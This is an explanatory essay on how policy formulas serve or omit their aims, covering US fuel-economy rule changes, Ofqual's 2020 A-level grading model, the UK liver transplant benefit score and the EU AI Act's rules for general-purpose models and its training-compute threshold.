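From model year 2030, a third row of seats will no longer make a vehicle a truck. Vehicles that qualify as trucks by their off-road design must meet all four remaining clearance measures, and those that qualify by their usefulness for work must reach a minimum score based on payload and towing capacity. Manufacturers will not be able to trade credits earned from model year 2028 onwards. NHTSA had complained that trading gave electric-car makers a windfall, paid for by companies that could have spent the money improving their own vehicles. In 2002, the National Research Council had recommended trading as a cheaper way to save the same amount of fuel.

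In the summary of its final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), NHTSA says it is removing "regulatory distortions" that led manufacturers to design vehicles out of line with demand. It also says the earlier standards were unlawful because they included electric vehicles in the starting fleet, and the law forbids the agency to consider those vehicles when deciding what is feasible.

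Opponents say the agency has abandoned the purpose of the 1975 Act. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Rollback of Fuel Economy* (2026) argues that the new standards for the next five years require lower fuel economy than new vehicles achieved in 2021, and that ignoring millions of existing electric vehicles distorts the analysis. California and other states, counties and cities sued on 2 October in the federal appeals court for the First Circuit. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued in the Second Circuit that week, and another group of environmental and consumer organisations, including Public Citizen, filed a separate challenge.

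Shepardson reported for Reuters, in *Les constructeurs automobiles soutiennent l'assouplissement des règles américaines*, that the main carmakers' association asked the First Circuit in early November to reject the states' arguments. The association's members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen. The American Petroleum Institute, which represents the oil industry, also filed in support of the rule. The deadline for new challenges was 30 November.

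### Whether the rule corrects an omission or changes the goal

Of the changes, the new truck definition is the most likely to be a correction. The National Research Council had identified the fault in the old definition about 25 years earlier, and the new one brings the truck class closer to the vehicles Congress wanted to treat separately. The new definition also explains some of the fall in the separate car and truck standards. Moving crossovers from the truck fleet to the car fleet lowers both averages, as in the first row of the invented example, although no vehicle has changed. NHTSA cut the truck standard for 2030 by 14.4 per cent largely for this reason.

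But moving vehicles between classes cannot change the average across all vehicles. The agency could have fixed the definition and adjusted the two standards to keep the overall requirement the same. The drop from 49.3 to 34.9 mpg comes from other decisions, mainly to exclude electric vehicles and to set lower requirements for gasoline ones.

The decision on electric vehicles is partly a question of law, which the courts can settle. Asking less of gasoline vehicles was a deliberate choice to give fuel saving less weight, and NHTSA described it that way. In the 2025 proposal it argued against weighing the need to conserve energy "too heavily" against other factors, because each further improvement saves less fuel. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026) gives the agency's estimates that the final rule will save manufacturers $1,289 per vehicle, cost drivers more than $1,600 in extra fuel over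 the vehicle's life, and increase gasoline use through 2050 by about 121 billion gallons, or 4.6 per cent. The agency also expects more new-car sales. Affordability is a legitimate goal under the Act's test of economic practicability, but the earlier rules had not left it out by accident.

The treatment of electric vehicles may create another gap. According to the 2025 proposal, regulators do not consider electric vehicles when setting the standard, but manufacturers can still count them towards meeting it. If a manufacturer must average 35 mpg and one in ten of its vehicles is electric, with an official rating of 100 mpg, its gasoline vehicles need to average only 32.6 mpg.

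Congress cut the penalty for missing the standard to zero in 2025. Even if the states win and the court restores the higher fuel economy figures, a manufacturer could ignore them without paying a fine until Congress brings the penalties back. EPA had been limiting vehicles' greenhouse gas emissions under a separate law, but it repealed those standards in February 2026 in its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*.

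## England's 2020 exam grades

In 2020 England's exam regulator had to meet a target for pupils as a group, but each pupil also needed a grade. A fuel economy standard also sets a target for a group, since it applies to the average of everything a manufacturer sells, but no one in particular is harmed if one model falls below that average.

Pupils in England take GCSE exams at about 16, and many take A-levels at 18. A-level grades run from A* to E, with U (ungraded) for a fail, and universities use them to decide whom to admit. In March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, closed schools to most pupils because of COVID-19 and cancelled that summer's exams. He considered postponing them, but nobody knew how long the emergency would last, and late results would have disrupted the following school year. Ofqual, the exams regulator, therefore had to oversee the awarding of grades without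 exams.

### The minister's direction and Ofqual's aims

On 31 March, Williamson told Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years" (*Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act*, 2020). This became the stated objective.

He also said the results should let pupils move on to further study or work, be based on their schools' judgements of their ability, and follow a common standard across schools. Pupils could appeal, but only over whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly. He said anyone who thought a grade did not reflect their ability should have the chance to sit an exam as soon as was reasonable.

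Ofqual (2020) replied on 15 April that the method should maintain standards and also be consistent and fair, and opened a consultation. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report published on A-level results day, lists the final aims. The first was to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. Ofqual also wanted to treat as many students as possible in the same way, to avoid systematically helping or harming students because of their background, and to choose a method that exam boards could run on time and, where possible, explain. In the consultation, 89 per cent of respondents supported the proposed aims.

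### Why Ofqual adjusted teachers' grades

For each pupil in each subject, teachers sent in the grade the pupil would most likely have got and the pupil's place in a rank order. Ofqual had more confidence in the ranking. Earlier research had found that about a third of teachers' estimated grades were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. But the estimates correlated fairly strongly with actual results (0.76 to 0.85), so teachers were good at judging which pupils would do better than others.

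The grades teachers gave in 2020 were optimistic too, with 37.7 per cent of A-level entries at A or A*, compared with 25.2 per cent in the 2019 results. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

Some schools also graded more generously than others, so using their grades unadjusted would have penalised pupils whose teachers were strict. Ofqual described fairness between pupils in the 2020 year group as the "key purpose" of standardisation, its term for adjusting the grades to a common standard. In its consultation, 54 per cent of responses supported relying more on statistics than on teachers' grades.

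### How the model worked

For each subject at each school, the model first predicted what share of pupils would get each grade, and then used the teachers' ranking to decide which pupils got them. The prediction for a given grade was

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's recent pupils who got that grade or better in the subject, measured over three years for most A-levels. The part in brackets adjusts for whether the 2020 group was stronger or weaker than earlier groups. Exam boards used the national A-level results of pupils with similar GCSE results to predict the share who would get that grade or better among the school's past pupils, *p*, and its 2020 pupils, *q*. Some pupils had no usable GCSE record, so the boards multiplied the adjustment by *r*, the proportion of pupils with a record in either the past or the 2020 group, whichever was lower.

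Ofqual illustrated this with a school where 42.7 per cent of past pupils had got a B or better. The national figures would have predicted 38.3 per cent for those pupils and 43.7 per cent for the 2020 group. The school's *r* was 0.89, so its prediction for 2020 rose to 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 per cent.

The boards then assigned the predicted grades to pupils in rank order. Finally, they placed every pupil in the country on a common scale of notional marks and set national grade boundaries that brought the overall results close to the prediction for the subject. A pupil just below a boundary could move up at this stage.

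This calculation did not use the teachers' own grades, so in larger groups a teacher's view of a pupil affected the result only through the ranking. Ofqual recognised that this put pupils in competition with each other. People had warned that a school might rank private candidates, who sit exams there but are usually taught elsewhere, below its own pupils to protect those pupils' grades. Ofqual removed private candidates from the calculation and fitted them back into the ranking afterwards.

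In its model, Ofqual also assumed that a school would do about as well as before with similar pupils, even if its results had been improving. It defended this with a study of GCSE results in which only 0.8 per cent of schools and colleges had improved by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. The assumption was therefore reasonable for nearly all schools but unfair to pupils at the few that really were improving.

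### The lowest-ranked pupil in a class of 20

A hypothetical school entered 60 pupils for a subject over the three years before 2020, and three of them, or 5 per cent, failed. In 2020 it entered 20 pupils whose GCSE results were much like their predecessors'. The adjustment was therefore zero, so the model predicted that 95 per cent, or 19 pupils, would pass, and the pupil ranked twentieth got a U.

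The twentieth pupil fails even if the teacher predicted a C and all 20 pupils did well enough to pass. If the twentieth pupil had worked harder and overtaken the nineteenth, the nineteenth would have failed instead. The final national adjustment is unlikely to help, because Ofqual's formula gives the twentieth pupil 50 notional marks and the provisional pass mark is 100.

The pupil could not have avoided the fail through better GCSE results alone. For the pupil to pass at the provisional boundary, the class's predicted pass rate would have to rise from 95 to 97.5 per cent. In Ofqual's illustrative table, 66.5 per cent of pupils in the lowest tenth nationally by GCSE results passed the A-level, compared with nearly all of those in the top tenth. Moving one pupil in 20 from the lowest tenth to the highest would therefore raise the predicted rate by only about 1.7 points, less than the 2.5 needed,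 so classmates would need better GCSE results too.

If each pupil in a class of 20 independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing, nobody would fail in about 36 per cent of years, and two or more would fail in about 26 per cent. The model instead turned the 5 per cent average into a quota. Ofqual's tests on GCSE English language showed the same effect on a larger scale, with schools' results varying less from year to year under the model than in real exams.

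The quota also applied at the top of the ranking. An outstanding pupil at a school where nobody had recently got an A* could get one only if the group's GCSE results raised the prediction enough or the national adjustment lowered the boundary.

Ofqual's worked example has the same outcome. A school with 35 pupils has a predicted pass rate of 96.9 per cent, and the pupil ranked thirty-fifth gets a provisional U.

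### Small groups

Past results are a poor guide to a handful of pupils, so Ofqual treated small groups differently. It measured a group's size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entering the subject in 2020 and the number in the past data:

*N* = 2 ÷ (1/*n*₂₀₂₀ + 1/*n*past)

Pupils got their teachers' grades if *N* was below 5 or the school had no past results in the subject. Between 5 and 15, the model blended the teachers' grades with the statistical prediction, and above 15 it used only the prediction. Three pupils with nine predecessors give an *N* of 4.5, so they get their teachers' grades. Eight pupils with 24 predecessors give 12, so the teachers' grades get a weight of 30 per cent. The class of 20 gives 30, so the model uses only the prediction.

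Because teachers' grades were generous, the rule favoured small groups, as Ofqual had expected. Ofqual considered lowering the grades of larger groups to stop the national total from rising, but it let the total rise because it did not want to lower those pupils' grades to offset other pupils' generous ones.

The effect is clear when music is compared with mathematics. In music, 69 per cent of schools and colleges had groups small enough to receive their teachers' grades, and the share of entries graded A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points from 2019. In mathematics, 9 per cent had groups that small, and the share rose by 0.8 percentage points.

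The table gives Ofqual's figures for the share of A-level entries graded A or above in different kinds of school, using the model's grades for 2020.

| School or college | 2019 | 2020 | Change, 2018 to 2019 | Change, 2019 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9% | 48.6% | −1.9 | +4.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | −1.5 | +1.2 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | −1.3 | +1.7 |
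| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | −1.5 | +2.0 |
| Sixth-form, further education and tertiary colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | −1.1 | +0.3 |
| Other | 24.4% | 28.0% | +0.8 | +3.6 |

Independent schools gained most and colleges least. One would expect this from the small-group rule, since independent schools tend to have smaller classes and colleges larger ones, but the table doesn't separate the rule's effect from changes in the pupils. Ofqual pointed out that different kinds of school also diverge in a normal year, but the gap between the largest and smallest change was 4.4 points in 2020, up from 2.7 the year before.

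### Accuracy

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of A-level grades, about 281,000, from what teachers had submitted. It left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. The share of entries graded A or above was 2.4 percentage points higher than in 2019, so the model kept national results fairly close to earlier years, as the minister had asked.

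Many of the teachers' grades were too high, so a reduction doesn't prove that the model was wrong. Ofqual had tested the model by using it to predict the 2019 results and comparing the predictions with the grades pupils got in their exams. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 per cent of the predictions were within one grade of the real result, excluding schools and colleges that entered fewer than ten pupils. At GCSE, 12 of the 22 subjects tested reached that level, and in English and mathematics the figure was at least 99 per cent.

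These results are less reassuring for individual pupils than they sound. A prediction counts as accurate even if a pupil who would have earned a B gets a C, but that pupil may lose a university place. Ofqual's accuracy figures also assume that the teachers' rankings were correct, which nobody could check in 2020. Even if the model had been wrong by two or more grades in only 2 per cent of cases, more than 14,000 A-level grades would have been wrong by that much.

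Ofqual answered that exams are imprecise too. It compared how often the model predicted the exact grade with how often ordinary marking produces the grade a senior examiner would have given, and found the two rates broadly similar. This is a fair defence of the model's average accuracy, but pupils can normally ask for a review of a badly marked paper, and pupils in 2020 had no exam paper to be reviewed.

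### Ofqual's equality analysis

Ofqual also tested whether the model's errors were related to pupils' backgrounds. In eight subjects, it compared each school or college's prediction errors with its proportions of girls, pupils from different ethnic groups, pupils with special educational needs, pupils eligible for free school meals and other groups. The links were mostly very small. The largest effect on accuracy was in GCSE history, where the model slightly overestimated results at schools with more white pupils eligible for free school meals. A 10-point increase in their share was associated with an overestimate of 1.6 points at grade 4, a standard pass. After applying the model to the 2020 entries, Ofqual analysed the results of individual students and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

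This answers the charge that the model widened the gaps between groups, except the gap between types of school. Ofqual never meant the model to narrow these gaps. The model carried forward each school's past results, so it largely preserved the existing gaps.

An analysis of group averages can't show whether the model treated individuals fairly. If it gives one low-income pupil a result one grade too low and another a result one grade too high, the average for low-income pupils is right, but the first pupil has still lost a grade.

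### The reversal and the rise in grades

A-level results came out on 13 August 2020. In a second direction dated the same day, Williamson repeated that his "over-riding priority" was for students to receive grades that reflected the work they had put in.

Ofqual abandoned the model within days, after a public backlash. AOL's *Statistical models used to award exam results to be reviewed* (2020) reported on 18 August that the official statistics watchdog would examine how regulators had developed such models. Sharon Witherspoon of the Royal Statistical Society, which had asked for the review, said the lack of transparency had distressed thousands of students and threatened public trust in statistics.

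According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), each student now received the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Teachers had graded 37.7 per cent of A-level entries at A or above, so at least that share received those grades. This was a rise of at least 12.5 percentage points in one year, compared with the 2.4 points there would have been under the model.

The reversal protected pupils whom the model had marked down, but removed much of the protection the model had given others. Pupils with strict teachers were again at a disadvantage to those with generous ones. Ofqual had also warned that inflated grades would be unfair to people from earlier and later years, who would compete with the 2020 group for places and jobs.

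### What the reviews covered

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) examined the exam regulators in all four UK countries. It found that their models shared a basic approach, combining teachers' predicted grades and rankings with past results. The office had ruled out judging individual students' results or the policy choice itself, as *OSR review of approach to developing statistical models* (2020) explained, so its review can't settle whether another method would have been fairer.

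When the watchdog published its review in March 2021, it said it was concerned that fear of another backlash had made public bodies less willing to use statistical models, and it set out lessons to address this (*OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models*, 2021). The Royal Statistical Society, which had asked for the review, was blunter about the models. Its statement, *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review of the use of models* (2021), attributed the regulators' retreat to "significant inconsistencies" in the results.

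### Omission, trade-off or impossible task

Ofqual had no way of knowing how each pupil would have done in an exam that never took place. Four regulators arrived at similar models, which suggests that the options were limited, although all four faced the same problem and may have shared blind spots. But even if errors were unavoidable, Ofqual could still influence who suffered from them and how badly.

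Ofqual accepted in its technical report that some students would get lower grades than they would have earned, and that a grade that is too low does much more harm than one that is too high. This was an argument for leniency, and Ofqual was lenient in some of its choices. But it made a deliberate trade-off and decided to keep results broadly in line with earlier years, because of the minister's direction, its own legal duty to maintain standards, and fairness to other year groups. Ofqual had also consulted in advance on how much weight to give statistics, though this is a more abstract question than whether a pupil should fail because of other people's results.

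The case that the formula omitted a goal rests on its effect on individual pupils. Williamson had set this goal in March 2020, long before the backlash, when he promised that students would receive a grade that reflected their work. The formula measured that work only through the ranking, and it did not limit the harm to a pupil who was badly placed. Ofqual recognised the danger in very small groups, where it wanted to avoid "anomalous and potentially indefensible adjustments", but a class of 20 had no such protection.

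The minister had provided two remedies outside the formula, but neither helped much. An appeal over data or procedure could not help a pupil whose fail followed correctly from the rules, and an autumn exam came too late for most university courses starting that year.

Ofqual could have protected some pupils with little effect on national results. Teachers predicted a fail for 0.3 per cent of A-level entries, but the model gave one to 1.8 per cent. If Ofqual had allowed a fail only where the teacher had predicted one, the pass rate would have risen by about 1.5 points. Nearly 11,000 entries would have avoided a U, and the share of A grades would not have changed. Pupils marked down from an A to a B would have needed a different remedy, and helping all of them would have brought back much of the grade inflation. Ofqual had openly put stable national results ahead of some of these pupils' interests.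 The fails are harder to explain that way, because preventing most of them would barely have changed the distribution of grades.

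## The UK's liver allocation score

The UK also uses software to rank patients for many donor livers, and the top-ranked patient gets the first offer. Ofqual abandoned its exam model within days of results day, but the liver formula has been in use since 2018, and a patient can wait for years while others rank higher.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe the system it replaced. Each transplant centre got the livers from donors in its own zone, and its doctors gave each one to whichever of their own patients seemed to need it most. A sicker patient at another centre could miss out because of where the donor had died.

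### Need, utility and benefit

In 2013 a working group began comparing ways of offering livers to adults who were not emergency cases. Its task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's current policy, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three options that were considered. Offering livers by *need* prioritises the sickest patients, although some will not live long afterwards. Offering by *utility* prioritises the people who would live longest with the new liver, so more of the sickest die waiting. Offering by *benefit* prioritises the people whose lives a transplant would extend the most. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*, a review article, describes a simulation in which the benefit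 method reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life. The working group recommended this method in November 2014.

### How the score works

The Transplant Benefit Score comes from two statistical models built from the records of past patients. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts how long they would survive after a transplant. Together they use 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood tests and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor. When a liver becomes available, the software scores the eligible patients of about the right weight and blood group. The centre treating the patient with the highest score is offered the liver for that patient, and its surgeons can decline the offer.

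Let *T*(*t*) be the predicted chance that the patient is alive *t* years after receiving this liver, and *W*(*t*) the chance that they are alive after *t* years without a transplant. The score is then

benefit = ∫₀⁵ [*T*(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*

The score is the area between the two survival curves over the first five years. The area under each curve is the average time that similar patients would live during that period. If 80 per cent of them survived all five years and the rest died immediately, the average would be four years.

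The score allocates only some of the livers. Emergency patients and several other groups are offered livers first. The software also reserves a random 10 per cent of the remaining livers for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, and ranks those patients by waiting time. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, rather than from brain-dead donors, still go to the local centre, whose doctors choose the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a monitoring report from October 2025, counts 6,623 transplants under the scheme, of which about 2,400 followed an offer to a patient chosen by the score.

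### Why the five-year limit matters

The table compares two invented patients who could both use the same liver.

| | Years lived in the next five, with transplant | Years lived in the next five, without | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 11 |
| Patient aged 62 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 8 |

The older patient ranks first under the five-year score, but the younger one would rank first if the score covered whole lifetimes. The score leaves out most of the younger patient's gain, 9.8 years, because it comes after the fifth year.

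The limit also makes the score much more like a measure of need, because the ranking then depends mostly on who would die soonest without a transplant. Doctors expect everyone on the list to live at least five years after a transplant, and the score counts no more than five, so the predictions with a transplant are all fairly similar. In the example, they differ by 0.2 years, while the predictions without a transplant differ by 2.2 years.

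Offering the liver to the older patient could still be the right choice, because the younger patient may survive long enough to get another. Suppose the younger patient has an 80 per cent chance of getting a later liver and the older patient a 30 per cent chance, and that each would gain as much from a later transplant as from one now. The expected combined gain is 8 + 0.8 × 11, or 16.8 years, if the older patient gets this liver, compared with 11 + 0.3 × 8, or 13.4 years, if the younger one does.

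But the younger patient has to receive the later liver. Waiting longer does not raise most patients' scores, so each sicker person who joins the list can overtake a patient whose condition is stable. If the younger patient's chance of a later liver falls to 40 per cent, offering this one to the older patient gives only 12.4 years, and the younger patient should have had it.

### Deaths on the waiting list

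Allen and colleagues built the two models from the national transplant registry and tested the score on a separate group of patients. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplants did not get worse. The scheme had met its aims, and this is the main argument for it.

The monitoring report covers a longer period. The table combines the report's yearly figures on what happened to adults in their first year on the list, leaving out those removed for other reasons. Each year starts on 20 March.

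| Joined the list | Had a transplant | Died or left the list because they got sicker | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–17 | 67% | 11% | 17% |
| 2018–20 | 72% | 7% | 17% |
| 2020–21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021–24 | 60% | 9% | 26% |

More people got transplants in the first two years of the scheme than before it, which would have reduced deaths under almost any rule. The figures for 2021–24 are better evidence for the score. Fewer patients got a transplant within a year than before 2018, yet fewer died or became too ill, as one would expect if livers were going to the people in most danger. There was no comparison group, though, so better care for waiting patients could be part of the reason. The advantage is also smaller after two years. By then, 13 per cent of those who joined the list in 2014–16 had died or left because they got sicker, compared with 12 per cent of those who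 joined in 2021–23.

### Younger adults

After 2018, a larger share of livers went to older patients, and death rates became more equal across age groups. The monitoring report found a statistically significant change in the ages of people receiving livers from brain-dead donors. A change in the ages of people waiting is unlikely to explain this, because the median age of adults joining the list stayed between 54 and 56.

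agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reports that younger patients were already waiting longer before 2018 and that the gap then widened. The scheme therefore made an existing difference worse.

Seven patient groups objected to the score in April 2025 in PSC Support's *NLOS Review*. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that doctors usually diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. The groups quoted a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that the score could rank older patients who were not ill enough to qualify for the list above many younger ones with severe liver disease. This suggests that the formula didn't rank patients only by how ill they were, but the study examined rankings, so it can't show how many younger patients died as a result.

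The groups also objected that the score counts only survival. One patient, who was 39 at transplant, had waited more than three years and by the second year could do nothing but nap on the sofa. The groups accepted that quality of life is hard to measure fairly across different diseases, but wanted the scheme to include it.

### Patients with liver cancer

The patient groups reported that NHS Blood and Transplant had adjusted the formula because of an "unintended consequence" for people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the liver cancer that the scheme covers. They cited two letters that clinicians wrote to *The Lancet* in 2023. The title of one described the algorithm's output as "implausible".

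The harm is harder to see in the overall transplant rates. The table combines the monitoring report's quarterly figures for the share of patients who had a transplant within a year of joining the list.

| Joined the list | Liver cancer | Chronic liver disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–17 | 74% | 68% |
| 2018–19 | 80% | 75% |
| 2019–20 | 69% | 73% |
| 2020–21 | 55% | 65% |
| 2021–24 | 66% | 61% |

Cancer patients who joined the list in the scheme's first year did better than before, but those who joined in the next two years did much worse. In 2020–21, 20 per cent of cancer patients died or left the list within a year because they got sicker, compared with 8 per cent in 2014–17. The share did not rise among people with chronic liver disease.

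The pandemic probably explains some of this. For several months in 2020, centres could give a liver to any urgent patient instead of the one selected by the score, and in early 2021 they suspended patients who were not urgent. People whose main problem is a tumour often have less advanced liver failure, so they may have seemed able to wait. The figures also include livers that doctors allocated themselves, which could have hidden a disadvantage in the score. The figures are consistent with a problem for cancer patients, but they don't show how much of it came from the formula.

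### The time limit, the cancer model and the data

According to the patient groups, the designers chose five years because they had no longer-term data when they set up the scheme. The groups thought this limit underestimated the benefit to younger people, and asked for more weight on years gained after the fifth. The invented example shows this effect clearly, but the time limit can't explain everything. A patient who is not ill enough to join the list should not normally be close to death. If the formula gives such a person a very high score, the fault is more likely to be in how the model uses age to predict survival without a transplant, which a longer window would not correct.

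The problem with cancer patients has a different source, so extending the window to ten years would not fix it. The score uses separate models for people with and without cancer, and only the cancer models account for the size and number of tumours. Nothing ensures that the models agree, so two people with the same blood results could get very different scores because one has a tumour, and the score might even fall when it should rise.

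Both faults are harder to fix because little data exists on long-term survival without a transplant. Of the adults who joined the list in 2014–16, about three-quarters had a transplant within two years and only 6 per cent were still waiting. Predictions for the third, fourth and fifth years are therefore based on a small and unusual group. This weakness matters most for younger patients, since more of them are expected to live that long without a transplant. As the British Liver Trust notes, benefit is the hardest of the three goals to check, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived if the surgeon had made the opposite choice.

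The choice of past patients also affected the models' results. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper for its Liver Advisory Group, statisticians reported unexpected results when they tried to update the models. They traced the problem to the year of registration used as the baseline, and the group agreed to replace the earliest year with the most recent period, 2013–16.

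### Reviews and changes

NHS Blood and Transplant put updated estimates into the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, although this was statistically significant in the models. Earlier, in September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes had accidentally altered how many patients appeared in the liver rankings, and it took eight days to remove the untested change.

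A committee led by the liver specialist Doug Thorburn then reviewed the whole scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the committee's draft report in September 2025, describes the main recommendations. The committee wanted a simpler score based on need that included quality of life and more clinical factors, and no longer used age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed extra points for certain diagnoses, an appeals process and a tool for calculating scores. PSC Support supported these changes but was alarmed that earlier agreed adjustments had gone unimplemented for more than five years. It asked for doctors to keep their discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because that discretion had helped some patients whom the score disadvantaged.

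In December 2025 the organisation's medical director for transplantation announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (Manas, 2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe and his co-authors had called the score's output implausible in their letter. The bulletin gave no date for a new score, and the policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most adults by the old one.

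### Whether favouring the young was ever a goal

The working group's brief set the goal of the longest survival from registration, with no five-year limit, and did not mention age. NHS Blood and Transplant's public page about the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, also promises more "life-years gained" from donated livers. A 30-year-old usually has more years to gain than a 62-year-old, so a score that counted all of them would often favour the younger patient. The score therefore omits part of its authors' goal, whether or not young people deserve special treatment.

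If the patient groups are right, the designers used five-year survival as a proxy because they couldn't measure survival beyond that. They may not have realised how strongly the limit would affect the ranking by age. The limit also served their other aim of preventing deaths on the waiting list, which might rise if the score looked decades ahead. The British Liver Trust says that all three goals matter but cannot have equal weight, because a different person would get the liver under each.

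People disagree about the separate claim that younger people should come first because they have had less life. Many would object to refusing a 62-year-old a liver for that reason, particularly if the younger patient could safely wait. Longer waits for younger people don't by themselves prove that the scheme failed, and the patient groups accepted that it was never meant to equalise waiting times.

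The committee's proposal to score patients by need could stop the system favouring older patients, but it would give a young person no credit for the decades they might live after a transplant. Patient groups had asked for more weight on those later years. The proposal addresses their complaint about age but still doesn't count the years beyond the five-year limit.

NHS Blood and Transplant has been more willing to favour children. In December 2026 it announced that children would often come ahead of adults for suitable adult hearts, after doctors and families protested that children waited five times as long as adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The liver policy already offers children's livers to other children before adults, and lets a child have part of an adult's liver when surgeons can split it,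 but it has no comparable rule that favours a 30-year-old over a 62-year-old.

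## The EU AI Act's additions for general-purpose models and intimate imagery

Unlike the liver score, which NHS Blood and Transplant can rewrite itself, the European Union's AI Act is a statute, so most changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote. Since the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, the Parliament and the Council have made two large additions. One put duties on the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The other banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people.

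### Duties tied to an intended purpose

The Commission sorted AI systems by intended use. It proposed to ban a few uses: manipulating people subliminally, exploiting vulnerable groups such as children, "social scoring" of citizens by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. It would allow a longer list of "high-risk" uses if providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, met requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and assessed their systems before selling them. Providers of most other systems would have few duties or none.

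The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal based high-risk status on a system's "intended purpose", as EU product safety law already did. The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

This suits a program that ranks job applicants, because its provider knows what the program is for and can test it on applications. A general-purpose language model can rank applicants, write code and summarise reports, and its developer may not advertise any particular use. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a ranking tool on such a model. The tool is high-risk, so the firm must show that the training data were suitable. But the model's developer chose most of those data, and the firm may have no way to inspect or change them.

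The Commission could not have fixed this later by adding general-purpose models to the list of high-risk uses, because a general-purpose model isn't a use. Its proposal also allowed new uses to be added only in areas that the law already named.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Council first responded by leaving these models out. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, circulated a draft stating that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) states that selling or using one "should not trigger any of the requirements".

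The exclusion was deliberate, at least in that draft. The technology was already known, since OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. A reasonable argument for the exclusion is that a developer can't foresee everything customers will do with a model, and the company that chooses a risky use is better placed to test for it. But that company can't repair a fault in a model that somebody else trained.

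The governments changed their minds during 2022. Under the Council's position that December, high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, once the Commission had adapted the requirements for those systems. A provider could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith. ChatGPT doesn't explain the Council's reversal, because diplomats had settled the text before OpenAI released it. The release came six days before ministers adopted the position, and it drew much more attention to the negotiations that followed.

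In June 2023, Parliament instead wanted duties on the models themselves, however they were used, including duties to reduce foreseeable risks and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. France, Germany and Italy then argued that codes of conduct would be enough for these models. The negotiators compromised in December 2023, and the 2024 Act has two levels of duties, which began to apply in August 2025.

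| Models covered | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Those with "systemic risk" | All of the above, and also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack |

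Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

The duty to inform other companies partly solves the recruitment firm's problem, because the developer must now explain what the model can and can't do. The duties on systemic risk go further than the 2021 design by covering harm that could spread widely from the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it.

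### What 10²⁵ operations measures

A model poses systemic risk under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to define in law, so the Act uses a proxy. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications.

For a typical language model, a common estimate of the total is

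operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is over.

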